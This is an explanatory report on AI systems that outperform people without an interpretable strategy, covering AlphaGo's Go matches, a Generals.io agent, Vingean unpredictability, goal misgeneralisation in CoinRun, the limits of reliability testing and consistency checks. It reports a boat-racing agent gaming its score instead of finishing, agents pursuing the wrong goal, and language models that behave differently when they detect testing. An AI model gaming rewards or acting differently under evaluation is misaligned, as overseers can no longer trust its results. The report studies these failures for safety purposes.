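# Superhuman AI performance without an interpretable strategy: what it implies for safety

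## What it means to outperform people without an interpretable strategy

Some AI systems do a task better than the best human experts, and nobody can explain how. Their developers know the code and the training procedure but cannot say why a system chose one action over another, or what kind of situation will make it fail. The first clear cases were in games. Systems that learn in broadly similar ways now read medical scans, forecast the weather and steer cars. One question in AI safety, the study of how AI can cause harm and how people can prevent it, is whether anyone should rely on such a system because of its results alone.

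The best-known case is a match of Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by London-based DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), a day-by-day record by DeepMind's chief executive, reports that neither side had a handicap, each had two hours plus overtime, and AlphaGo won 4-1.

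### Two moves nobody expected

Move 37 of the second game made the match famous. *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go* (Snell, 2016) quotes a Wired report that AlphaGo, playing Black, left a group of stones in the lower half of the board to play elsewhere, just beneath a lone white stone. Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional commentating in English, at first thought someone had relayed the move wrongly, as *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* recounts. Fan Hui, the European champion, who had advised AlphaGo's developers after losing 5-0 to an earlier version, was also puzzled for about ten seconds before he saw a point in it. Lee took an unusually long time to respond, and lost the game. Google, DeepMind's owner, put the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000.

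In game 4, Lee made the surprising move. He had taken territory along the edges, and commentators were beginning to expect him to lose when he wedged a stone into the centre at move 78. Google also put the chance of that move being played at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo answered badly at move 79, when it estimated its chance of winning at about 70%. That estimate did not drop sharply until move 87. AlphaGo then played a run of very poor moves and resigned after move 180.

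By game 5 observers could no longer tell AlphaGo's errors from its discoveries by looking at them. When the program played something odd early on, Hassabis recorded that it looked like a mistake but might have been a good new idea. (He later called it a bad mistake.)

### How the program chooses a move

AlphaGo and its successors share a basic design. The successors include AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, and KataGo, an open-source program that many regard as the strongest at Go today. At the core is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that training tunes until the right inputs produce the right outputs. One network takes a board position and gives every legal move a probability of being worth playing. Another takes a position and estimates the chance of winning from it. (Later programs use one network with both outputs.)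 A tree search then combines the two, repeating the same cycle thousands of times before each move:

1. Starting from the current position, the search follows the most promising move, then the most promising reply, and so on, until it reaches a position it has not yet examined.
2. The network evaluates that position.
3. The search carries the result back along the path, updating the average value of each move on it and the number of visits, meaning how many times the search has gone that way.
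4. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits.

In 2016 AlphaGo also repeatedly played positions out quickly to the end of the game and combined the results with the network's estimate. Discover's *Go, Go AlphaGo* describes this playout method.

"Most promising" has an exact meaning. In its usual form the score of a move is

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average value the search has found for the move so far, P is the probability from the network, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of visits to the move, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Take invented numbers, with c = 1 and N = 100. A natural-looking move has P = 0.40, 95 visits and an average value of 0.50, so it scores about 0.54. An odd one has P = 0.01, a single visit and an average of 0.60, so it scores 0.65 and gets the next visit. If the positions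 behind it keep coming back at 0.60, the odd move will in time collect the most visits and end up on the board. A program can reach a move like 37 this way. The same formula suggests what may have gone wrong at move 78, and one commentator guessed as much at the time: a reply with a tiny P gets few visits or none, so the search may have barely looked at what Lee was about to play.

AlphaGo's network first learned to imitate about 30 million moves from strong human players, then improved by self-play, in which a system learns by playing against copies of itself. AlphaZero started from random play and used no human games in training. After each batch of games, training moves the network's move probabilities toward the search's visit counts, and its estimates of who will win toward the games' results. As the network improves, so does the search, which then produces better training data for the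 network.

AlphaGo played move 37 because its search visited that move most often. It did so because the positions that followed received high values, which came from millions of tuned numbers, none of which has a name. This explanation is true, and anyone with the program can print out every step. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that KataGo can weigh 26,000 variations in 20 seconds, but the full list would be of no use to a player. A player wants a teacher to say something like "this group has no room to live, so chase it toward your own wall". The player can check that sentence and use it again, because it names things that turn up in other games. Nobody wrote any such sentence into the code, and training does not produce one.

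Fan Hui found a reason for the move within ten seconds, and it may have been a good one. But it was his own interpretation after seeing the move, and nothing shows that the program's calculation used the same idea. This gap in understanding need not be permanent. Researchers have since extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

### Superhuman compared with whom?

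Calling a program superhuman means comparing it with some group of people, in some setting, by some measure. Two results from 2026 show how much the comparison depends on those details.

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for an online strategy game in which two players expand across a grid, see only the cells near their own, and try to capture the opponent's base. Training took seven days on four graphics processors. Unlike the Go programs, the agent uses no search. Its network maps each observation directly to a move, twice a second, on a laptop. Over two months on the game's public ladder, it won 946 of 1,147 rated games. It beat the player the community considers the best ever 189-67, and another top human 32-18.

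It also came first in ten weekly standings in a row. Straka and colleagues point out that these form one continuous record rather than ten separate tests, since a player who leads one week starts the next near the top. They therefore recomputed everyone's rating from all 173,776 ranked games of the period, and the result depended on how they calculated the ratings. In the Elo system, which chess also uses, a constant K sets how strongly recent games count. The chance that some other player was at least as good was 0.3% with K at 10, 6% at 20, and 25% at 40, where a rating reflects only about the last ten games. Among the 571 players with at least 100 games, the figures were 0.2%, 3% and 11%. A different rating system put the agent ahead of those 571 with 98 to 99% probability, but this fell to between 65 and 72% when the team assumed that a player's rating grows less certain during time away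 from the game.

The agent came first under every variant, and its head-to-head scores are hard to dispute, so "superhuman" seems a fair description of its win rate in one-against-one games on this ladder. That description doesn't extend to the team version of the game, which nobody has trained the agent to play. The agent is also beatable, since humans won 192 times. The strongest player had some 250 games in which to look for a weakness and lost most of them, but a ladder gives players no particular reason to look for one.

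The other result is Shin Jin-seo's 2-1 win over KataGo in July 2026. Shin, the world's top-ranked Go player, played the three-game match to mark ten years since AlphaGo. He started each game with a two-stone handicap in his favor, worth roughly 18 points, and had five hours on his clock, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. He lost the first game because of one bad error in a corner, after his estimated chance of winning had passed 99%. In the second, he followed an opening sequence of more than 50 moves without error, cut KataGo's large central group in two at move 102, and held on to win by 4.5 points. He won the third by 11.5 points, and his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%.

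The Korea Times put the handicap in the third game at 18.5 points and Shin's chance of winning before the first move at 99%. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that the handicap and the clocks were meant to make the match roughly equal, and many experts had said that even one win would be a success for Shin. These accounts don't really conflict, because win probabilities like the 99% come from Go programs, which learn the value of a position from their own games. The 99% is a forecast for a player about as strong as KataGo playing Shin's side, and game 1 showed that a human's chances can be far from that forecast.

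Before the match, Shin said that beating such a program on even terms was currently impossible. Afterwards, he said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently even with two handicap stones. Three games are too few to show that he could, because a player with a one-in-three chance of winning each game would still win at least two of them about 26% of the time.

### Terms, and what exactly is hidden

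In this report, a system's performance is superhuman when its results on a stated task are better than those of the best people, under stated conditions and by a stated measure. A strategy is the set of regularities in how a system chooses its actions, regardless of the results. People can identify some of these regularities without looking inside the system. For example, Shin, who spent months studying KataGo, remarked that it does not take desperate risks even when it is behind.

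A system is opaque when people can see its inputs and outputs but nobody can explain, in terms people can use, how it gets from one to the other. Human.exe, one of the older programs on the Generals.io ladder, lost 13-0 to the opaque agent but is not opaque itself. Each turn, it goes through about thirty hand-written plans in a fixed order and plays the first that applies, so anyone who reads its code can say why it moved.

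An explanation is an account of why a system gave a certain output. It can come from the system itself, a tool or researchers, and it can be wrong. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a system works, and also the field that tries to increase that understanding by studying a system's internals. Straka and colleagues tried this on a small scale by examining the agent's 56 attention heads, the components that control which parts of the input the network draws on. They found most of them unreadable. But after the two armies had met, while the enemy base was still out of sight, one head focused on the patch of the map containing the base or one next to it on 79% of turns, against 12% for random guessing. This looks like a running estimate of the base's location, though the team notes that they have not shown that the agent's moves depend on it.

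Performance evidence is what people know about a system from its results alone, such as test scores, trials and its record in use. It applies to new cases only to the extent that they resemble the old ones. A difference between the cases in a system's training or testing and the cases it meets later is called a distribution shift. The Generals.io ladder had a small one when two event weekends added lookouts and tunnels, which are not in the base game, to the maps. Results also hide the difference between the average case, which is how well a system does over typical cases, and the worst case, which is how badly it can do on the case that suits it least. The agent's 82% win rate is an average, so users can't infer from it how the agent would do against the most difficult possible opponent.

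People can fail to understand a system's method, its aim, or the limits of its skill, and AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee has an example of each. At move 37, everyone knew that AlphaGo was trying to win, but nobody could see how the move helped. Move 167 of the same game looked slack and seemed to give Lee a chance, and commentators called it a blunder because they assumed the program was playing for a big margin. The move makes sense given that DeepMind had built AlphaGo to maximise its probability of winning, so it would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. At move 79 of the fourth game, AlphaGo's aim was clear and its method had worked for three games, but nobody knew where its skill ended.

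In a game, the aim is at least explicit. Straka and colleagues gave their agent +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and nothing else. When a system learns from people's ratings of its answers, training may instil a different aim from the one its developers intended, and good results do not rule that out. Users can manage without knowing a system's method, but not knowing its aim or limits is more dangerous, and a long winning record can hide both.

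That leaves three questions. Can anyone predict what an opaque system will do in a situation it has not encountered? Can good enough tests of its performance substitute for an explanation? And is it fair to ask for an explanation, when Go professionals often play a move because it feels right and can't explain it further?

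## Predicting results without predicting moves

People can often predict the result an opaque system will reach without being able to predict any of its steps. The idea goes back to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who once tried to write about a human with artificially boosted intelligence. In a passage quoted in *Vingean uncertainty*, on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, he recalls his editor replying, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can't work out what a much cleverer character would do. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge said that writers who tried to extrapolate technology were meeting "an opaque wall across the future", because machines would become more intelligent than the people writing about them.

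Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, thought that one could sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the actions that lead to it. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he imagines a friend driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he is confident that they will arrive, and would be just as confident if they had started from another house. He makes the same point about Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, playing an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so he would guess the same next move for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player is a prediction about how the game will end.

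### Why the moves are out of reach

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains why you can't predict exactly how a better player will move. If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in a 1997 match, would move in any position, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. You can't play that well, so you can't make those predictions. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) treats unpredictability as a formal impossibility result for AI safety.

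This argument is sound, but its conclusion is fairly narrow. It rules out predicting every move, but a decent player can guess many of a champion's moves, such as obvious recaptures. Someone who guesses each move correctly 95% of the time will get all 40 moves of a game right only about 13% of the time, and the wrong guesses will tend to come where the champion's extra skill matters. The argument also fails in games as simple as noughts and crosses, because anyone can learn to play them perfectly.

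A reader of the Arbital page objected that a person could predict every move Deep Blue makes by working through its program with pencil and paper. That's true, though it would take centuries, but the person would be running Deep Blue rather than predicting it. They would get the move without a reason for it that a player could use, just as they would from a printout of AlphaGo's calculations.

### What a rating predicts

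The Elo rating system shows how much someone can know about a result while knowing nothing about the moves. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. With equal ratings, E is 0.5. With a lead of 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, so E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Over 100 games that means about 91 points, which could be 91 wins and 9 losses or 82 wins and 18 draws. The position on the board does not appear in the formula, so nobody can get a next move out of it.

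The formula can also convert a score into a rating difference. The Generals.io agent's 189-67 record against the game's best human player is a score of 0.74, or a lead of about 180 points. Someone who had never seen the game could use that number to bet sensibly on their next hundred games, provided both kept playing as before.

But a process doesn't need skill to have unpredictable steps and a predictable result. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) pointed out that you also can't predict the moves of an opponent who plays at random, yet you can be confident that you will win. Another reader, in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, made the same objection using coin tosses, which nobody can predict individually, even though a long run will come out close to half heads.

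One reply is that a coin does not correct for interference. If someone forces the first ten tosses to be heads, the later tosses won't make up for it, whereas the friend who meets a closed road will find another way to the airport. Arbital offers another reply, using an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you estimate the probability of every legal move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. You therefore make the same predictions for both players on any single turn, but you should react to a surprising move in opposite ways. Deep Blue plays the move that comes out best in its search, so if it plays one you thought unlikely, the move probably has a merit you missed, and you should lower your estimate of your own chances. If RandomBlue plays the same move, your chances have improved, because it chose at random a move that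 you had good reason to think poor.

This reasoning is a case of what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics. The design stance uses what the thing is built to do, which is how people know, without opening an alarm clock, that it will ring at seven. With the intentional stance, one treats the thing as an agent, works out what goals and information it has, and predicts that it will do whatever best serves those goals given that information. His example in "Intentional Systems" (1971) was a chess computer. The computer's opponent can't follow the program, so the best way to predict the computer's reply is to look for the best reply.

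Someone facing a much stronger player can't take that last step, because they can't find the best reply themselves. They can still predict that the move, whatever it is, will help the player win. Dennett also noted that the stance assumes the system is working properly, and that predicting a malfunction requires going back to the design or the physics.

### Deep Blue's move 44

In game 1 of the 1997 match, Deep Blue was losing when, at move 44, it moved a rook to the far end of the board for no visible purpose. Its operators resigned one move later. The usual account of this move comes from Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), in which Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, says that a bug had left the program unable to select a move, so it played one at random. Kasparov's side reportedly found that the more natural rook move lost by force some 20 moves later, and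 concluded that Deep Blue had calculated that far ahead. Kasparov lost the next game, resigning in a position where analysts soon found a probable draw.

Some parts of this story are better supported than others. The bug was described by a first-hand source, though fifteen years later. Silver's account of what Kasparov concluded came from Frederic Friedel, who was advising Kasparov on computers. It is a guess that the misreading unsettled Kasparov enough to make him lose the second game, and he had plenty of other reasons to be unsettled.

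If the story is right, Deep Blue played one move as RandomBlue would, and Kasparov's team interpreted that move in a way that would have been right if the program had been working. Whether this was a reasonable mistake depends on how often the program malfunctions. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a working program plays a deep move that looks pointless once in 500 moves. Suppose it malfunctions once in 1,000 moves, and half of those malfunctions produce a pointless-looking move. A pointless-looking move then has about a 20% chance of being a bug. If malfunctions happen once in 100 moves, the chance is about 72%. Kasparov's team had no way to know the rate. Anyone who sees a strange decision from an opaque system with a strong record has the same problem. The record is a reason to think the decision is clever, but it only helps to the extent that it also shows how often the system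 malfunctions.

### What the prediction takes for granted

Yudkowsky says he has to assume that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to manage it, and knows the city. Confidence in these assumptions justifies confidence that they will reach the airport, but the argument isn't evidence that any particular driver or AI system meets them. The argument applies to an AI system only if people know its goal, reaching that goal is what they mean by success, its skill extends to the new case, and nothing it does along the way matters to them.

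A chess program on a screen easily meets all four in ordinary play. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* observes that a novice can't imagine everything such a program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over. That assurance is weaker when the program controls a robotic arm. At a Moscow tournament in July 2022, a chess-playing robot gripped a seven-year-old opponent's finger and broke it, the president of the city's chess federation told the news agency TASS. The robot's playing strength was irrelevant to this risk, because chess ratings don't measure whether a player injures an opponent.

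In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an agent to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would finish the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared, crashing into other boats and catching fire as it went. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average. Someone could have correctly predicted its very high score and still wrongly expected it to race well.

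Skill also transfers less well to new opponents and settings than a single rating implies. Yudkowsky remarks that knowing a city is a fact about the driver and the city together, so a driver who never gets lost in one city may get lost in another. An Elo rating uses one number for a player's strength against everyone, so it can't show that a player is unusually weak against one particular opponent. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, no set of ratings can predict all three results.

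### The agent that ran past the coin

The remaining assumption, that people know the goal, is the hardest to check, because a system with the wrong goal can pass every test on cases like those it trained on. The standard demonstration is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Langosco, Koch and colleagues. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training makes the ones that led to reward more likely. The agent played CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward was 10 points for touching the coin. In all 100,000 computer-generated training levels, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

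The agent became good at reaching the coin. The team then moved the coin to random places in new levels. The agent still dodged the enemies and jumped the gaps, but it generally ran past the coin to the right-hand end of the level. Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases like this, where an agent keeps its skill in a new situation but doesn't pursue the intended goal.

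A little probability shows why all that training didn't help. Let "coin" be the goal of getting the coin and "right" the goal of reaching the right-hand end. After watching the agent's behaviour τ, an observer should update as follows:

P(coin | τ) / P(right | τ) = [P(coin) / P(right)] × [P(τ | coin) / P(τ | right)]

Both goals lead to the same behaviour on every training level, so the last fraction is 1. The observer's odds therefore stay the same whether they watch one level or 100,000. Watching a single level with the coin somewhere else can change those odds a great deal.

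Training has a similar gap because the reward fits both goals equally well, so something else must determine which one the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to pick up whichever stand-in is easier to learn. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in the training had made color more important than shape.

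"Reach the right-hand end" was only a guess at what the agent had learned, and the team tested it. They replaced the end wall with one the character could walk through, in case the agent had been heading for the wall. All 114 times it got there, it walked through and kept going right. But the part of the system that estimates future reward, which training uses to guide the choice of moves, gave its highest values to positions next to the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to those values. So the two parts had learned different stand-ins for the coin. Saying that the agent had "a goal" may be too generous, except as a short description of where it goes.

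Langosco and colleagues also give a test for distinguishing a wrong goal from a loss of skill, which works much like a quantitative version of Dennett's intentional stance. They compare how probable a path would be if it came from an agent with some goal and if it came from a simple mechanism that reacts only to its immediate surroundings. If the reward is low and the path fits an agent better, the failure counts as goal misgeneralisation. They tried this on a small grid with paths they had designed to represent each kind of failure. The calculation gave a 99.99% probability of an agent for paths that headed efficiently to the goal's old location, and about 7% for paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorised route. This shows that the definition separates clear cases, but the team acknowledges that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

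Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) reproduced the CoinRun result in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, ran it again on 50,000 test levels. Their standard agent got the moved coin on 59.13% of levels, while a policy that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and dropping right got it on 55.50%. Any agent that crosses a level will often run into the coin by chance, so the standard agent's score is weak evidence that it had partly learned to seek the coin. The team thinks the 3.63-point difference probably comes from avoiding lava and monsters. In one level their agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin visible behind it.

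Varied training usually fixes the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better when only 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins, and Shah and colleagues found that spreading coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Mazes needed more variation. An agent trained to find cheese that was always near the top right corner kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear over quite a large area. Someone also has to know what to vary. In CoinRun that's obvious once the agent has run past the coin, but when thousands of features happen to occur together in training, it may not be obvious until something goes wrong.

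Armstrong and colleagues tried to do without rewards in the new levels. Their algorithm compared 50 unfamiliar levels with the training data and produced two candidate goals. A person picked the right one from a pair of pictures, and the agent practised pursuing that goal before the test. It then got the coin on 71.70% of levels. Without the person's choice, it pursued a mixture of both goals and got the coin on 65.42%. This is an improvement, but outsiders can't easily repeat the result because the algorithm is proprietary, and two of the five researchers work for a company, Aligned AI. The method also works only if the right goal is among the candidates.

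These are small agents in toy games, and none of them is superhuman, so the experiments don't measure how often large systems learn the wrong goal. They show that an agent can succeed for a long time without revealing whether it learned the right goal, and that skill makes the failure worse because a competent agent can pursue the wrong goal effectively. Some language models also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, which makes it harder to collect the cases that would distinguish one goal from another.

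### Trusting a successor

The same problem arises in AI theory when one system has to decide whether to build a more capable one. In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares ask how the first system could justify trusting the second when it can't work out what the second will do. People did something like this with Deep Blue. The Alignment Forum's entry on *Vingean reflection* notes that its programmers couldn't predict its moves but knew how it searched the tree of possible games, which gave them good grounds to believe it was trying to win.

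Fallenstein and Soares argue that the usual model of a rational agent, which picks the action with the highest expected value, does not capture this kind of abstract reasoning. They review work on agents that rely on formal proofs instead. Such an agent might follow the rule "act only after proving, in formal system T, that the action is safe". To approve a successor, it has to prove the general statement that every action the successor takes is safe, but it does not have to list those actions.

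Suppose the successor follows the same rule and acts only when T proves that the action is safe. The first agent then needs to know that whatever T proves safe really is safe. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that a system like T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. The first agent would therefore have to prove each of the successor's actions safe in advance, which is the work it was trying to avoid. It can approve a successor that uses a weaker system, but that successor can only approve one whose system is weaker still. *A simple model of the Löbstacle*, a post on the problem, describes trust in one's successors as necessary but hard to justify.

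Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) made some progress by using a proof-checking system to let this kind of reasoning repeat over several rounds of replacement, though they had to assume a stronger mathematical axiom. More recently, *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin) proposes that programs able to rewrite themselves should have to supply a proof with each change. But Fallenstein and Soares think real systems are unlikely to base their behavior entirely on proofs. A proof also needs a precise statement of what it is supposed to prove. For the CoinRun agent, that would be something like "it heads for the coin wherever the coin is", and nobody has worked out how to say that in terms of the numbers in its network.

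## What testing can establish without an explanation

Few opaque systems have any proven properties, so most of what people know about them comes from tests. A test with no failures supports an exact claim about how often the system fails, but that claim is weaker than many people expect.

### What a clean run shows

Suppose a system fails each trial with probability p, and no trial influences another. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is then (1 − p)^n. If p is high, a clean run takes a lot of luck. The usual convention is to rule out every value of p that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest value left is the one for which

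(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After n trials with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is very close to 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 trials with no failures, the limit is 0.3%, so a system that fails three times per thousand on average could still pass them all. If one of the 1,000 trials fails, the limit rises to about 0.47%.

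The 95% means that someone who always set limits this way would set them too low at most 5% of the time. It isn't the probability that this particular system is within the limit.

Trials are often less independent than they look. If a program always gives the same answer to the same input, running 50 cases 20 times each gives 50 trials, not 1,000, and the limit is 5.8% instead of 0.3%. Selective reporting is another problem. A system that fails 0.3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 1,000 trials without a failure. If a developer tests 20 such systems and their failures are unrelated, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will pass. If the developer then releases that system and reports only its result, the 0.3% limit means very little.

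### Systems that must almost never fail

A failure rate somewhere below 0.3% is acceptable for a program that suggests Go moves, but aircraft need a far lower one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, started from a common requirement for civil airliners of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over its 30-year life. By the 3/n rule, showing that a system meets the requirement would take three billion hours without a failure.

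Littlewood and Strigini preferred a Bayesian calculation, which starts from what an observer believes before the test and updates it. An observer with no prior opinion, who has watched a system run for t₀ hours without failing, should give it this probability of running for another t hours:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half. After a thousand hours without a failure, an observer can therefore infer a 50% chance that the next thousand will also pass without one. To infer the same chance for the next billion hours, the observer would have to watch for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without seeing a failure.

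An observer who already has good reasons to trust the system needs less testing. But in one of their examples, someone wants an even chance of a million hours without failure and can test for only a thousand. That person must more or less believe the system has that chance before the test begins. Engineers usually base such a belief on knowing how a thing works, keeping the design simple, or changing an older, trusted design only a little. With an opaque system, they don't know how it works, and often the design isn't simple either.

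Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, calculated how long it would take to test a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies tested in parallel would still need 114 years. Testing faster than real time helps only if the system receives inputs infrequently. If each input takes a tenth of a second to test, a system that receives one input a day needs only 1.32 years of testing. A flight controller receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at that speed would be no faster than real time.

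Repairing faults as they appear doesn't solve this problem. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose developers fixed each fault they found. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the estimated mean time to the next failure became 3.6 times as long, but the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. Common faults show up early, leaving the rare ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

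A repair can also introduce a new fault, so strictly speaking the count of failure-free hours starts again after each repair. Retraining a neural network is a drastic repair, because it can change the system's behaviour on cases unrelated to the original fault.

Cheap computing has since made very long simulated tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted this when they returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, but pointed out that a tester then has to trust the simulator and the "oracle", whatever decides whether each answer was right. They also complained that readers credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can show. They had set no such limit, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for.

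### How many miles prove a car safe?

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research institute RAND, applies the same calculation to driverless cars. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths on American roads per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to go 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than ordinary traffic. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

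That calculation is the easy case because it assumes no deaths. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to estimate the death rate to within 20%, and how far to show that they are 20% safer than human drivers.

| What the miles should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
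| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row requires so many miles because the test compares two small numbers. Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would be involved in about 124 deaths and the safer cars in about 99, and chance can easily move such counts by ten. If the cars were only 5% safer, the test would require 215 billion miles.

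Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone can't show that driverless cars are safe in terms of deaths or injuries. Only crashes seem common enough for a statistical comparison with human drivers, and even that may take years. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015, with 11 crashes. But a low crash rate is weak evidence of a low death rate unless driverless cars crash in the same ways as people do. A car that avoids nearly all scrapes in car parks could still have a rare fault at motorway speed.

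One objection to the RAND calculation is that it ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 message to a system-safety mailing list, a researcher who had redone the calculation with colleagues argues that nobody would develop a vehicle without many precautions, so a realistic calculation should ask how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify. Even then, strong claims remain hard to prove, and the result depends heavily on the initial confidence. Driverless taxis now accumulate miles while carrying passengers, but somebody had to decide to let them start before those miles had been driven.

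### When the cases change

All these figures assume that the test cases come from the same source as the cases in use, and in the same proportions. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to test a program in one setting and calculate how reliable it would be in another. They remarked that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another.

An invented example shows how much this matters. A machine fails on 0.1% of ordinary cases and on 50% of unfamiliar ones. A person fails on 0.3% of both. A tester gives each of them 10,000 ordinary cases and counts about 10 failures for the machine and 30 for the person, so the machine comes first. But in use, 1% of cases are unfamiliar, and the machine's true failure rate is

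0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 50% = 0.099% + 0.5% ≈ 0.6%

That is twice the person's rate. Across 10,000 cases in use, the machine fails about 60 times, and 50 of those failures come from 100 unfamiliar cases.

A longer test of the same kind wouldn't have helped. A million ordinary cases would measure the 0.1% failure rate very precisely but wouldn't reveal the 50% failure rate on unfamiliar cases. A test drawn from real use would have exposed the problem quickly, since 1,000 cases would include about ten unfamiliar ones, and the machine would fail on about five of them. The machine deserves first place if fewer than about 0.4% of cases are unfamiliar, so the right choice depends on how common unfamiliar cases are, which the test score doesn't measure.

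The example overstates the person's reliability, because people also do worse on unfamiliar cases. But even a person who failed on 20% of them would have an overall failure rate of about 0.5% and would still do better than the machine.

Adding unfamiliar cases to a test requires someone to know what to vary, as in CoinRun, and a case that is unfamiliar to the machine may look ordinary to a person. Engineers in other fields can avoid this problem. A bridge that holds 50 tonnes will also hold 40, so one test with a heavy load covers all lighter loads. Littlewood and Strigini argued that software has no dependable equivalent of load, because it fails on particular combinations of inputs rather than above some level of strain.

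Someone who knew that the CoinRun agent simply headed right could have predicted, without testing, what it would do when the coin was moved. Without such an explanation, the 1% share of unfamiliar cases is at best a guess about the future. If an opponent who knows the machine's weakness chooses the cases, that share can rise to 100%.

### Catching contradictions in answers nobody can grade

Counting failures also requires someone who can recognise them, which is difficult when the system is better than every available judge. A chess program's wins show that it plays well, but no human can reliably say which of its judgements were wrong.

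*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed looking for contradictions between a system's answers. Suppose a system gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. Nobody knows the right figures, but a team can't win the tournament without getting through the group stage, so at least one answer is wrong.

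The general method needs a rule in two parts. P is a relation between questions, and Q is a relation that must hold between the correct answers whenever P holds between the questions. If f is the system, the test is whether

P(x₁, x₂, …) implies Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

A person has to be able to check P and Q, but doesn't need to know any of the correct answers.

The chess tests used Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program similar in design to AlphaZero, with 400 visits per position. It rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Swapping the two sides' pieces shouldn't change the rating for the player whose turn it is. Rotating or reflecting a board with no pawns and no castling shouldn't change the rating either, and neither should playing the only legal move. The rating should stay roughly the same after the program's own recommended move.

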